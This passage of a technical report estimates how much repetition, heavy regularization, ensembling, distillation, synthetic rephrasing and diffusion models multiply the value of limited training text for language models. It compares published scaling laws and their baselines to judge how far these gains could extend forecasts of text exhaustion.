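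*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* also begins with stronger regularization, which lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 on 100 million tokens. Its experiments cover 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, with the number of epochs tuned. In these runs, having less text raised the loss of large models more than that of small ones, whereas the usual scaling law implies an equal increase. The paper's formula for its main results therefore couples model size and data, and it fits better than the 2023 law. Because the formula describes the best loss attainable with each amount of text, it gives no multiplier for a particular number of epochs.

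Researchers haven't settled on a replacement for the 2023 formula. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposes another law that allows for overfitting and reports the lowest extrapolation error on all five published sets of language-model runs that he tested. Baron and colleagues compared several laws on their own runs and found that the one by Lovelace and colleagues generally fit best.

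### Model size and the amount of unique text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of repetition from training runs, so they don't have to choose a formula for it. For each model size, they trained a series of models on fresh text for one epoch, then found how much fresh text would match the loss of each run on repeated text. This is the inversion described earlier, with a measured curve in place of a fitted one.

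The main grid has 175 runs, with 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so two epochs gave a multiplier of about 1.9 to 2.0. The average value of a repeated token fell with more epochs, and fell fastest in runs with few training tokens per parameter. At 5 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, eight epochs were no better than one. At 300 tokens per parameter, eight epochs gave a multiplier of about 5.6, compared with 6.6 under the 2023 law. In 21 of the 80 cases where a direct comparison was possible, the repeated run ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. Formulas of the 2023 type cannot reproduce this result, because D′ never falls below U.

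How many epochs a larger model can tolerate depends on whether its text grows too. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell steadily with size:

| Parameters | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Both results can be explained by the extra loss from repetition being nearly proportional to R × N/U, the combination Lovelace and colleagues use in their simpler penalty. This extra loss rises in proportion to model size when the text is fixed, but hardly changes when text and model grow together.

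Until the forecast exhaustion date, developers can enlarge the model and the text together, so the tolerable number of epochs should stay roughly constant. After that date, the text is fixed and only the model can grow. In Chai and Xiong's fit, making the model four times larger on the same text halves the best number of epochs. The multiplier for a given number of epochs also falls as the model grows. On 1 billion tokens, four epochs had the effect of 3.4 times the unique text for a model with 59 million parameters and 2.8 times for one with 1 billion parameters.

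*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It fits the same exponential formula to runs with 14 million to 600 million parameters and 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, but lets R* vary with model size and unique tokens per parameter. A constant R* fits about 40% worse. In the fitted formula, model size has almost no net effect on R* when the corpus is fixed, so R* depends mainly on the amount of unique text, U, and falls approximately as U^−0.42. R* is about 11 at 1 billion unique tokens and 2.7 at 30 billion, the largest corpus in the study. The paper supports the common advice of four epochs only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the compute-optimal ratio, and recommends fewer epochs for larger models.

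The two studies disagree on whether more text per parameter makes repetition more valuable or less. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference partly to inverting a fitted law, which magnifies small errors. On their own grid, the values inferred from a fitted law showed no trend with tokens per parameter, while the measured values rose. At large sizes, though, measured values are also sensitive to small errors. When they trained a 59-million-parameter model for two epochs on 25 billion tokens, the second epoch was worth 0.85 of a fresh one, but an error of 0.002 in the loss could move that value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. The disagreement could also come from weight decay, which Chai and Xiong did not use and the other study tuned, but neither explanation is conclusive.

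### Differences within the text

A corpus of tens of trillions of tokens mixes sources, and repetition harms some more than others. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated with unique text while keeping the text's share of the training mixture fixed. Going from one to four passes raised the loss on mathematical text only slightly, but the loss on Wikipedia text rose sharply after two. Chai and Xiong found that repeating computer code does more harm than repeating books. Reading each portion of the text many times in a row was also far worse than going through the whole set once per epoch.

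Large collections also contain much repetition before any second epoch. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) searched for pairs with nearly the same meaning among about 190 million web documents, after exact and near-exact copies had been removed. In small samples, the similarity between closest neighbours rose predictably with sample size, but it rose much faster once the collection reached hundreds of billions of tokens. The paper also found that the more capable a model is, the more similarly it responds to a text and its translation during training, so such pairs act more like exact repeats.

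To estimate the effect on loss, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. Small models followed the usual scaling trend, but larger ones fell increasingly short of it. The experiment used exact copies as a worst case, so it overstates the damage from texts that only share a meaning. The effect on m is unclear because m is a ratio of the values of repeated and fresh text, and fresh text is also worth less if new web pages often duplicate the meaning of old ones.

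### A multiplier for tens of trillions of tokens

One way to compare the laws is to calculate the multiplier for four epochs at three scales. The first is a model with 40 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens, close to the size of most of the experiments. The second is the 8.7-billion-parameter test from 2023, where the measured loss implies a multiplier of 3.3 to 3.5. The third extrapolates to 1.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion unique tokens, the same ratio of tokens to parameters as in the first. Each multiplier is relative to fresh text at the same model size. For the laws of Lovelace and colleagues, the calculations use the versions with four new constants.

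| Law | 800 million tokens | 44 billion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 | below 1 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, weight decay 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, fitted to the 2023 runs | 4.0 | 3.1 | below 1 |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

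The laws nearly agree at the smallest scale, but their predictions for 30 trillion tokens range from repeated text being worth almost as much as new text to repetition giving a higher loss than a single epoch. The low estimates of repeated text's value arise because the benefit of more text shrinks as the corpus grows, while the overfitting penalty keeps rising in two of the fits. A small error in an exponent has a very large effect on this extrapolation, since 30 trillion tokens is about 700 times the unique text in the 8.7-billion-parameter test. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their exponents at the scale of leading models.

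The test at 44 billion tokens gives some reason to discount the lowest results. The law fitted with the usual weight decay implies a multiplier of only 1.6 there, about half of what the large model achieved, although differences in text and training recipe may explain some of the gap. But the law fitted to the 2023 runs comes much closer to the large model's result and still implies a multiplier below 1 at 30 trillion tokens, so the pessimistic extrapolation is hard to dismiss. Strong weight decay almost removes the decline, which suggests that the multiplier at 30 trillion depends on how well developers regularize very large models.

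For a corpus of tens of trillions of tokens, a reasonable working multiplier for four epochs is about 3, slightly below the 3.3 to 3.5 from the largest test to allow for some decline with scale. The plausible range is 1 to 3.7, where 1 applies if repetition turns out to be useless at that size and developers avoid it. A multiplier of 5 would take five to seven epochs under the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues or the refits by Lovelace and colleagues. It would take closer to nine under Chai and Xiong's measurements at 20 unique tokens per parameter, but those come from models with at most 361 million parameters. The ceiling of 16.4 lacks comparable support because it depends on dozens of epochs, which no large model in these studies completed without overfitting.

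## Multipliers reported for methods beyond simple repetition

Repetition is the simplest way to spend extra compute on a fixed amount of text, but the benefit fades after a few epochs. Other methods regularize larger models, average several models, generate new text from old documents, or change what the model predicts. Their reported multipliers run from about 1.3 to 17.5. Much of that spread comes from differences between baselines, so each multiplier is useful only alongside its baseline training recipe.

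### Larger models with heavy regularization

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss can go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, more epochs and more parameters soon stop helping. Going from the smallest model to one nearly ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

That recipe uses a weight decay of 0.1, a value that developers have largely copied from earlier models. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for both 600 million and 1.4 billion.

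With these settings, larger models were always better. The losses at the four sizes fit

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters

The limit of 3.43 gives the multiplier of 2.29. The largest model trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters and ran for eight epochs, reached a multiplier of 2.09. The two multipliers are close because the formula puts that model within 0.04 of the limit.

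The gain requires much more compute. A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million parameters, so this model is 140 times larger. By the rule C = 6ND, training it took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1,100 times as much as a single pass over the same text with the compute-optimal model.

### Averaging several models

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the models in their ensembles on the same text with different random starting points and data orders. One explanation for the benefit, which they take from earlier theory, is that a single training run tends to learn only some of the features of the data that can each support a good prediction, and independent runs learn different ones.

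As more models of 300 million parameters were added to the ensemble, its loss approached 3.34. Three models, with 900 million parameters in total, already achieved a lower loss than 3.43, the limit for a single model of unlimited size trained with the regularized recipe. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay from the best settings for a single model lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, even though each model then overfit more.

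The estimated loss of 3.17 and the multiplier of 5.17 are extrapolated limits as both the number of members and their size grow without bound. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, 7 billion in total, and a multiplier of 3.75. On the reference curve, that multiplier corresponds to a loss of about 3.27, so the last 0.1 of the improvement in loss is extrapolated. If each member trained for 16 epochs, as the paper's rule for ensembles implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, some 11,000 times the compute of the single compute-optimal pass.

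Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At each token count they trained four sizes of model, formed ensembles of up to five, and took the same two limits. The regularized recipe stayed roughly twice as data-efficient as the standard one, and the ensembles stayed more than five times as efficient. These results are encouraging but cover only an eightfold range of data.

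### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, which would make it unattractive as a product. *Distillation* reduces the compute needed by training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

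The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best regularized model of the student's size. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of its parameters. The paper doesn't report a multiplier for the student, but inverting the reference curve gives about 2.8, up from 1.6 for the regularized model. The student takes the same compute to run as that model, but developers still have to train the ensemble and generate the text.

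A student can improve on a single teacher of its own size. When one 300-million-parameter model taught another, the student matched the regularized recipe's limit of 3.43, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.3. The real text has to stay in the training mixture, because training only on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

### Continued training on mathematics

The 17.5-fold figure from Kim and colleagues comes from comparing eight averaged copies of Llama 3.2 3B, each given 4 billion further tokens of mathematical text, with one copy given 73 billion. Four averaged copies already outscored the single copy, with an average score of 40.4% against 39.2%. The eight copies' lead comes mainly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they scored 53.0% against 49.5%. On MATH, a harder set, they scored 23.5% against 23.4%.

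This number isn't comparable to 3.75 or 5.17, because it compares benchmark scores of a model that had already been trained on a great deal of other text. It applies only to the mathematical text added at the end, so using it for the whole stock would fail to count the earlier training text.

### New text from the same documents

Distillation also trains a model on generated text, but the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues generates that text from each document in the training set rather than from scratch. It uses the same 200 million tokens, which come from 164,000 web documents, and its main experiments train a model with 300 million parameters. The baseline repeats the real text with well-tuned regularization and reaches a loss of 3.55, so the paper's multipliers are measured against a stronger baseline than those in the 2025 paper.

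In the simplest version, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrites every document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The rewrites average 708 tokens and the originals 1,243, so 32 rewrites of every document total about 3.7 billion tokens, 18 times the real text. Kim and colleagues tuned the share of synthetic text in training and the number of epochs. The loss fell to 3.41, equivalent to a multiplier of 1.48, and was levelling off by 32 rewrites. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, so the model was not just better at predicting Wikipedia-style articles.

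The other versions join everything generated from one document into a single long one, a *megadoc*:

- Stitched rephrasing puts all the rewrites of a document one after another and the original at the end. It has a multiplier of 1.64.
- Latent thoughts splits the original into equal pieces and inserts a generated explanation of how each continuation follows from what came before. It has a multiplier of 1.80.

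Placing the original last worked slightly better than placing it first. The authors suspect that recovering a detailed document from looser summaries is a harder and more useful exercise than summarizing it.

Megadocs gained more from additional generations than separate rewrites did, apparently because they allow longer training before the model overfits. The best number of passes over the real text rose from 16 to 32 and the best synthetic share from 75% to 90%, a combined increase of about five times in training steps. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings tuned for separate rewrites, megadocs still gave a lower loss, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of generations.

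Those settings imply that training takes about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP on separate rewrites and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP on megadocs, or 4 and 20 times as much as the baseline. Generating 3.7 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model adds about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, which is more than training on the separate rewrites takes.

A more serious problem for a forecaster is that the generator, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on trillions of tokens from outside the experiment, and some of what it learned from them may reach the student through the rewrites. The multiplier counts only the 200 million tokens, much as the transfer experiments of Hernandez and colleagues left English text out of their data counts. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think the gain is not just distillation from a stronger model. A student five times larger gained more from the same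 synthetic text, and in earlier work models improved by training on their own rewrites. But neither result shows how large the multiplier would be if the generator had learned only from the text it was rewriting.

The gains from synthetic text and ensembling seem to add to each other. An unlimited ensemble of ordinary 300-million-parameter models has an estimated loss of 3.31. Each of the three kinds of synthetic text lowers that loss by at least 0.12, which on the reference curve is a further multiplier of about 1.5. Simple rephrasing gives a single model a similar multiplier, so multiplying the gains from synthetic text and ensembling is a fair approximation here. However, an unlimited ensemble of self-distilled models has an estimated loss of 3.32, no better than an ordinary ensemble, so a forecaster should not multiply the gains from self-distillation and ensembling.

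### NanoGPT Slowrun

The largest multipliers measured by loss come from *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest run by the AI research company Q Labs. Contestants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track allows practically unlimited compute. The opening entry followed Kim and colleagues' 2025 recipe, with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a weight decay of 1.6.

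The announced multiplier rose from 2.4 to 5.5 and then to 10 within a few weeks. Q Labs reached 10 with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens. The ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 per token, and its loss matched what "a standard LM baseline" would reach with 1 billion tokens.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the company, gives that baseline as a reference curve for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training small language models. The curve joins 11 points with straight lines, from 100 million to 2 billion tokens, and each point is the lowest loss among three model sizes. The baseline models apparently train on the text only once, since the contest's repository describes nanochat as a one-epoch baseline.

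The table lists the multipliers from this curve for the main steps on the unlimited track. The multipliers are interpolated from the published losses, and the GPU-hours are the listed running times multiplied by the number of H100 chips.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Multiplier | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One regularized model | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 27 February | Ensemble of eight | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
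| 4 March | Changes to the architecture | 3.185 | 6.4 | 57 |
| 7 March | Longer training; each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 | 128 |
| 13 March | Ten models; some layers run several times | 3.089 | 8.9 | 309 |
| 19 March | More repeated layers, larger models | 3.045 | 10.1 | 704 |
| 23 April | More models and further tuning | 3.001 | 12.1 | 2,176 |

The announced multipliers of 5.5 and 10 fit this curve, but 2.4 does not. Even the opening entry corresponds to 3.9 on the curve, so the 2.4 was probably measured against a different baseline. The rise from 2.4 to 10 therefore overstates the progress during the contest. On this curve, the multiplier rose from 3.9 to 10 in three weeks, while compute rose more than a hundredfold. By the repository's comparison, the March result used nearly 9,000 times as much compute as the one-epoch nanochat run.

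Running layers several times, which Q Labs calls looping, makes the network deeper without adding parameters. In the March ensemble, each model trained normally for the first half of training. After that, each pass through its 30 layers ran layers 15 to 24 four extra times before running the last five.

Mandal and colleagues then looked for a way to obtain many models with less compute. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two epochs and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. A high learning rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and a low one lets it settle into a new one. After the first few cycles, each copy is also trained to match the predictions of the copy before it. They then use a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

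Two such runs, totaling 256 epochs, reached a loss of 3.003 and a multiplier of 12.0. Eight independent models with the same total number of epochs reached a multiplier of 10.0. The new method matched those eight models after 56 epochs, or 67 if it was also limited to averaging eight copies. Without the step in which copies learn from their predecessors, the loss was 3.028, which corresponds to a multiplier of 10.8. A larger version with five runs and 960 total epochs reached a loss of 2.987 and a multiplier of 12.9. It needed about 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and more in practice because of the looped layers.

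These multipliers are large partly because nanochat does badly with so little text, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens. Mandal and colleagues' own 1.8-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.80 after one ordinary epoch, a multiplier of 2.3, and 3.365 after four epochs, a multiplier of 4.0. A better model and modest repetition therefore account for a factor of four before any averaging. Relative to the four-epoch run, the best result has a multiplier of about 3.2. This is not far from the 3.75 for Kim and colleagues' ensemble, which was also measured against a baseline that repeats the text.

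One advantage of the contest over the 2025 paper is that every multiplier lies within the range of the baseline's runs and comes from trained models. But the curve is nearly flat at these losses and visibly noisy. Nanochat's loss falls by 0.020 between 1.4 and 1.6 billion tokens but by 0.034 over the next 200 million. An error of 0.02 in the curve would change the 12.9 by about 1.1. Contestants also choose their changes by the loss on the same held-out text, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

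Mandal and colleagues report a multiplier of 16.0 when they use average accuracy on three benchmarks instead of loss. This figure is much less precise than the one based on loss. A change of one percentage point in accuracy, about the standard error on a single benchmark, would move it to roughly 13 or 19.

### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change on every pass, so repeating a document gives the model a new prediction task.

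Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million, 50 million or 100 million unique tokens. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters and trained for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving.

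The paper expresses the gain through R*, the repetition constant in the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. Its fits put R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 or 32 for autoregressive models. Taken literally, these values raise the ceiling on the multiplier from about 32 to about 500. The multipliers are nearly equal at four epochs, 4.0 for diffusion and 3.9 for autoregressive models, but at 100 epochs they are 91 and 31.

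A forecaster can't replace 15 with 500 in the formula, because each constant compares repeated text with fresh text for the same kind of model. Diffusion models learn much less from a first pass. At the compute-optimal point for one epoch, their loss was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for autoregressive models. Most of the large constant therefore reflects diffusion models catching up with autoregressive ones. If the losses in this experiment followed the reference curve of Kim and colleagues, the final improvement from 3.71 to 3.55 would be equivalent to training on only about 1.5 times as much text. This conversion is rough because the two papers use different web text and tokenizers.

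Catching up is expensive. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate the compute at which diffusion draws level for U unique tokens as

C = 192 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 16,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 150-fold but raises the compute for compute-optimal training only 100-fold, so diffusion needs relatively more compute as the dataset grows.

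Both kinds of model used a weight decay of 0.1, and later work has found that this setting explains most of the difference. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. An autoregressive model that read randomly masked text averaged 48.0% on six benchmarks, against 48.1% for a diffusion model. Ordinary regularization did better than either, averaging 50.0% with weight decay raised to 0.5 and 51.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

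These results conflict with an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which masking and one form of dropout did not stop autoregressive models from overfitting. They attributed diffusion's advantage to the many orders in which it predicts tokens, and autoregressive models trained on 16 different token orders came close to matching diffusion models. Varying the order may well help, but Gao and colleagues show that it isn't necessary.

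*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* makes the most direct comparison, applying strong weight decay to both autoregressive and diffusion models. With 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the weight decay lowered the autoregressive loss from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion loss from 3.60 to 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the remaining gap of 0.06 does not prove that diffusion is worse. Results at 140 million and 664 million parameters were similar. These results show little sign that diffusion is more data-efficient than a well-regularized autoregressive baseline.

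Masking itself may still be useful. The same paper trains an autoregressive model on each passage together with a randomly masked copy, which requires an additional forward pass at every step. Compared with strong weight decay alone, this lowered the loss by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1.4 billion. In the limit of large models, the gain is equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text, for datasets of 200 million to 400 million unique tokens. The largest benchmark gain was 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it is less persuasive because the baseline had scored below random guessing.

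### The reported figures together

The table lists each multiplier with its own baseline. "Limit" marks an extrapolation to unlimited model size and, for methods that average models, unlimited ensemble size. We converted published losses to get the distillation and first diffusion figures.

| Method | Unique tokens | Baseline | Multiplier | Parameters or compute spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | Repetition with ordinary weight decay | 2.09 trained, 2.29 limit | 1.4 billion parameters, 8 epochs |
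| Ensemble, same paper | 200 million | Same | 3.75 trained, 5.17 limit | Five models, 7 billion parameters in total |
| Distilled ensemble, same paper | 200 million | Same | About 2.8 | 300 million parameters to run, plus training eight teachers |
| Ensemble for mathematics, same paper | 4 billion, mathematics only | Default settings on 73 billion tokens | 17.5, from benchmarks | Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model |
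| Rephrasing, Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million | Well-regularized model of the same size | 1.48 | 32 rewrites per document by an outside model; 4 times the training compute |
| Stitched rephrasing, same paper | 200 million | Same | 1.64 | 32 rewrites per document; about 20 times the training compute |
| Latent thoughts, same paper | 200 million | Same | 1.80 | 32 explanations per document; about 20 times the training compute |
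| Slowrun ensemble, Q Labs | 100 million | Nanochat, apparently one epoch | 10 | 18 billion parameters in total, about 700 GPU-hours |
| Saved copies from five runs, Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | Same | 12.9 | 1.8 billion parameters per copy, 960 epochs in total |
| Diffusion, Prabhudesai and colleagues | 100 million | Autoregressive, ordinary weight decay | About 1.5 | 500 epochs, against 50 for the baseline |
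| Diffusion, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* | 100 million | Autoregressive, strong weight decay | No clear gain | 140 million to 664 million parameters |
| Masked copies of the text, same paper | 200 million to 400 million | Autoregressive, strong weight decay | About 1.3, limit | An additional forward pass at every step |

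## How much of a reported multiplier a forecast can use

A reported multiplier compares a method with one baseline, on a small corpus, with whatever amount of compute the researchers chose. A forecaster needs to know how much further the method would stretch the stock of text than the forecast already assumes, at the size of the largest training sets. To estimate this from the reported multiplier, the forecaster has to check four things: whether the forecast already includes part of the gain, whether developers could afford the compute, whether the gain holds on far more text, and whether lower loss brings the abilities developers want.

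### Overlap

The 2024 effective stock already includes a factor r for repetition, which Villalobos and colleagues capped at 5, so only a gain beyond r is new. If a method matches a single pass over m₁ times as much text, it multiplies the stock by m₁/r. A tenfold gain over a single-pass baseline therefore doubles the stock if r is 5, or multiplies it by about 3.3 if r is 3, as the central figure of 300 trillion tokens suggests.

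Many papers use a baseline that already repeats its text. If the baseline's own repetition is worth b times a single pass and the method is worth m times the baseline, the stock grows by

m × b/r

When b and r are about equal, m counts in full, so a fivefold gain over a baseline with well-tuned epochs contributes a factor of 5. If the stock estimate is based on repetition being worth a factor of 5, but it turns out to be worth only 3, the same gain contributes only a factor of 3.

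An abstract rarely identifies the baseline, so a forecaster has to find the curve that the paper inverts and then the settings of the runs behind it, which are often in an appendix. The number of epochs matters most, followed by whether the researchers tuned it at each data size and what weight decay they used. In the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, an appendix on overfitting lists the best number of epochs for the standard recipe as 8 for the two smaller models and 4 for the two larger ones. The 600-million-parameter baseline is one of the larger two, so it was trained on its 200 million tokens four times. That is close to the repetition assumed in the stock estimate, so the multipliers of 3.75 and 5.17 need almost no reduction on this account.

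The 12.9 multiplier from the Slowrun work includes the gain from repeating text, because the nanochat baseline apparently reads its text once. Dividing by 5 to remove that gain leaves 2.6. The figure of 3.2, measured against the same model after four epochs, is a better guide because it also removes the advantage of a stronger model, which leading developers presumably already have.

Better filtering also overlaps with the stock estimate, which already assumes that only 10 to 40% of the text is kept. The gains are probably small anyway. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more text.

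Multipliers for different methods overlap, so multiplying them together is safe only when each one was measured with the others already in place. The figures for strong weight decay (2.29), ensembling (5.17), latent thoughts (1.80) and diffusion (1.5) multiply to 32, but nobody has measured a combined gain close to that. The 5.17 already includes strong weight decay, and diffusion's advantage largely disappears once the ordinary model also uses strong weight decay. The closest thing to a measured combination is the 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues that joined ensembling to synthetic text. Its estimated limit is a loss of about 3.19 or slightly lower, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 5 on the reference curve.

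### Compute

The single-model version of the regularized recipe used 7 parameters per unique token and trained for 8 epochs. On U unique tokens it takes

C = 6 × 7U × 8U = 336U² FLOP

The recipe would need a model with 280 trillion parameters and about 5.4 × 10^29 FLOP to train on 40 trillion tokens, about the size of Llama 4 Scout's training set. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP when the stock of text runs out, so the recipe would need roughly ten times that compute to achieve a multiplier of 2.1. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, the stock runs out a year earlier, when the largest run uses about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and the recipe would need 90 times that.

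Even the tenfold gap is an underestimate, because the corpus would be larger by the exhaustion date. An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens with a repetition factor of 3 contains about 100 trillion unique tokens. Applying the recipe to them would take 3.4 × 10^30 FLOP, nearly 70 times the forecast budget, which would be enough for only 12 trillion tokens. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pre-training compute at fourfold a year, and at that rate a 70-fold increase would take about three years.

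All this assumes that the best model size grows in proportion to the text. The 2025 experiments give this some support, because at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens, the best number of epochs stayed around 16 and the best weight decay around 0.8. The table uses the same assumption to scale several versions of the recipe to 40 trillion tokens.

| Version | Parameters needed to run it | Multiplier at 200 million tokens | Training FLOP at 40 trillion tokens | Relative to 5 × 10^28 |
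|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.5 parameters per token, 16 epochs | 60 trillion | 1.6 | 2.3 × 10^29 | 5 |
| One model, 3 per token, 8 epochs | 120 trillion | 1.9 | 2.3 × 10^29 | 5 |
| One model, 7 per token, 8 epochs | 280 trillion | 2.1 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 11 |
| One model distilled into another of the same size | 60 trillion | 2.3 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 30 |
| Five models, 7 per token each, 16 epochs | 1,400 trillion | 3.75 | 5.4 × 10^30 | 110 |
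| Eight models distilled into one | 60 trillion | 2.8 | 6 × 10^30 | 120 |

(The 1.9 comes from the fitted curve for model size. The distillation rows assume 32 epochs for each teacher, following the paper's rule for ensembles.)

A smaller single model keeps most of the gain. Going from 7 parameters per token to 3 cuts compute by more than half and lowers the multiplier only from 2.1 to 1.9. Going down to 1.5 saves no more compute, because the smaller model needs twice as many epochs.

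Distillation adds a lot of training compute. The student distilled from eight models was trained on a total of 33 billion tokens, 160 times the real text, and its teachers also had to be trained. Substitutes for an ensemble that need less compute have mostly failed. In early experiments by Kim and colleagues, training ten models jointly instead of separately improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. Averaging the models' parameters, which would leave one model to run, gave nearly random benchmark scores when the models were trained from scratch. It worked in the continued training on mathematics, where eight averaged copies scored 41.3% and the ensemble scored 40.6%. The saved copies of Mandal and colleagues look more promising, since they matched eight independent models with about a quarter of the epochs.

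Baron and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ensembles by another route. Their fitted law tells a developer how to divide a compute budget between model size, epochs and number of models, and a second model becomes worthwhile only above about

C = 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP

For 40 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 10^30 FLOP, 20 times the forecast budget. The exact figure is unreliable because the fit covers only 25 million to 400 million tokens, but, like the table, it suggests that ensembling becomes worthwhile only at high compute.

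Synthetic text has different compute requirements, because the generator does not have to grow with the corpus. An 8-billion-parameter model could rewrite 40 trillion tokens 32 times for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is negligible next to the roughly 9 × 10^29 FLOP that training with the same settings would take. It is not known whether such a small generator could still produce useful training text for a model thousands of times its size.

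### Scale

The measurements use 0.1 to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and 40 trillion is 25,000 to 400,000 times as much. The main reason to expect a multiplier to hold across that gap is that Kim and colleagues fitted similar exponents and asymptotes to their three recipes. Baron and colleagues also expect comparable gains on larger datasets if compute grows along with the data, though they tested their full recipe only on 100 million tokens.

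The fitted exponents differ by up to 0.01, though. A difference that large could turn a multiplier of 3.75 at 200 million tokens into anything from 2.2 to 6.4 at 40 trillion.

The points at the larger token counts are the least reliable of the four behind each curve. Kim and colleagues trained the same four model sizes on every corpus, so their largest model had 7 parameters per token at 200 million tokens but only 0.9 at 1.6 billion. Estimating the limits at 1.6 billion tokens therefore requires extrapolating much further in relative model size, and those limits are the main evidence that the gain persists.

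Another fit to the same web dataset gives a sense of how uncertain the extrapolation is. For well-regularized models of unlimited size, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* obtains

L(U) = 2.249/U^0.125 + 0.306, with U in billions of tokens

The curve's asymptote is 0.31, compared with 1.89 to 1.96 for Kim and colleagues. At 200 million tokens the curve gives 3.06, close to their 3.43 for the same kind of limit. At 40 trillion tokens, which is further than either paper extrapolates, it gives 0.90 and their reference curve gives 2.0. Different tokenizers may explain the gap at 200 million tokens, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of two at 40 trillion.

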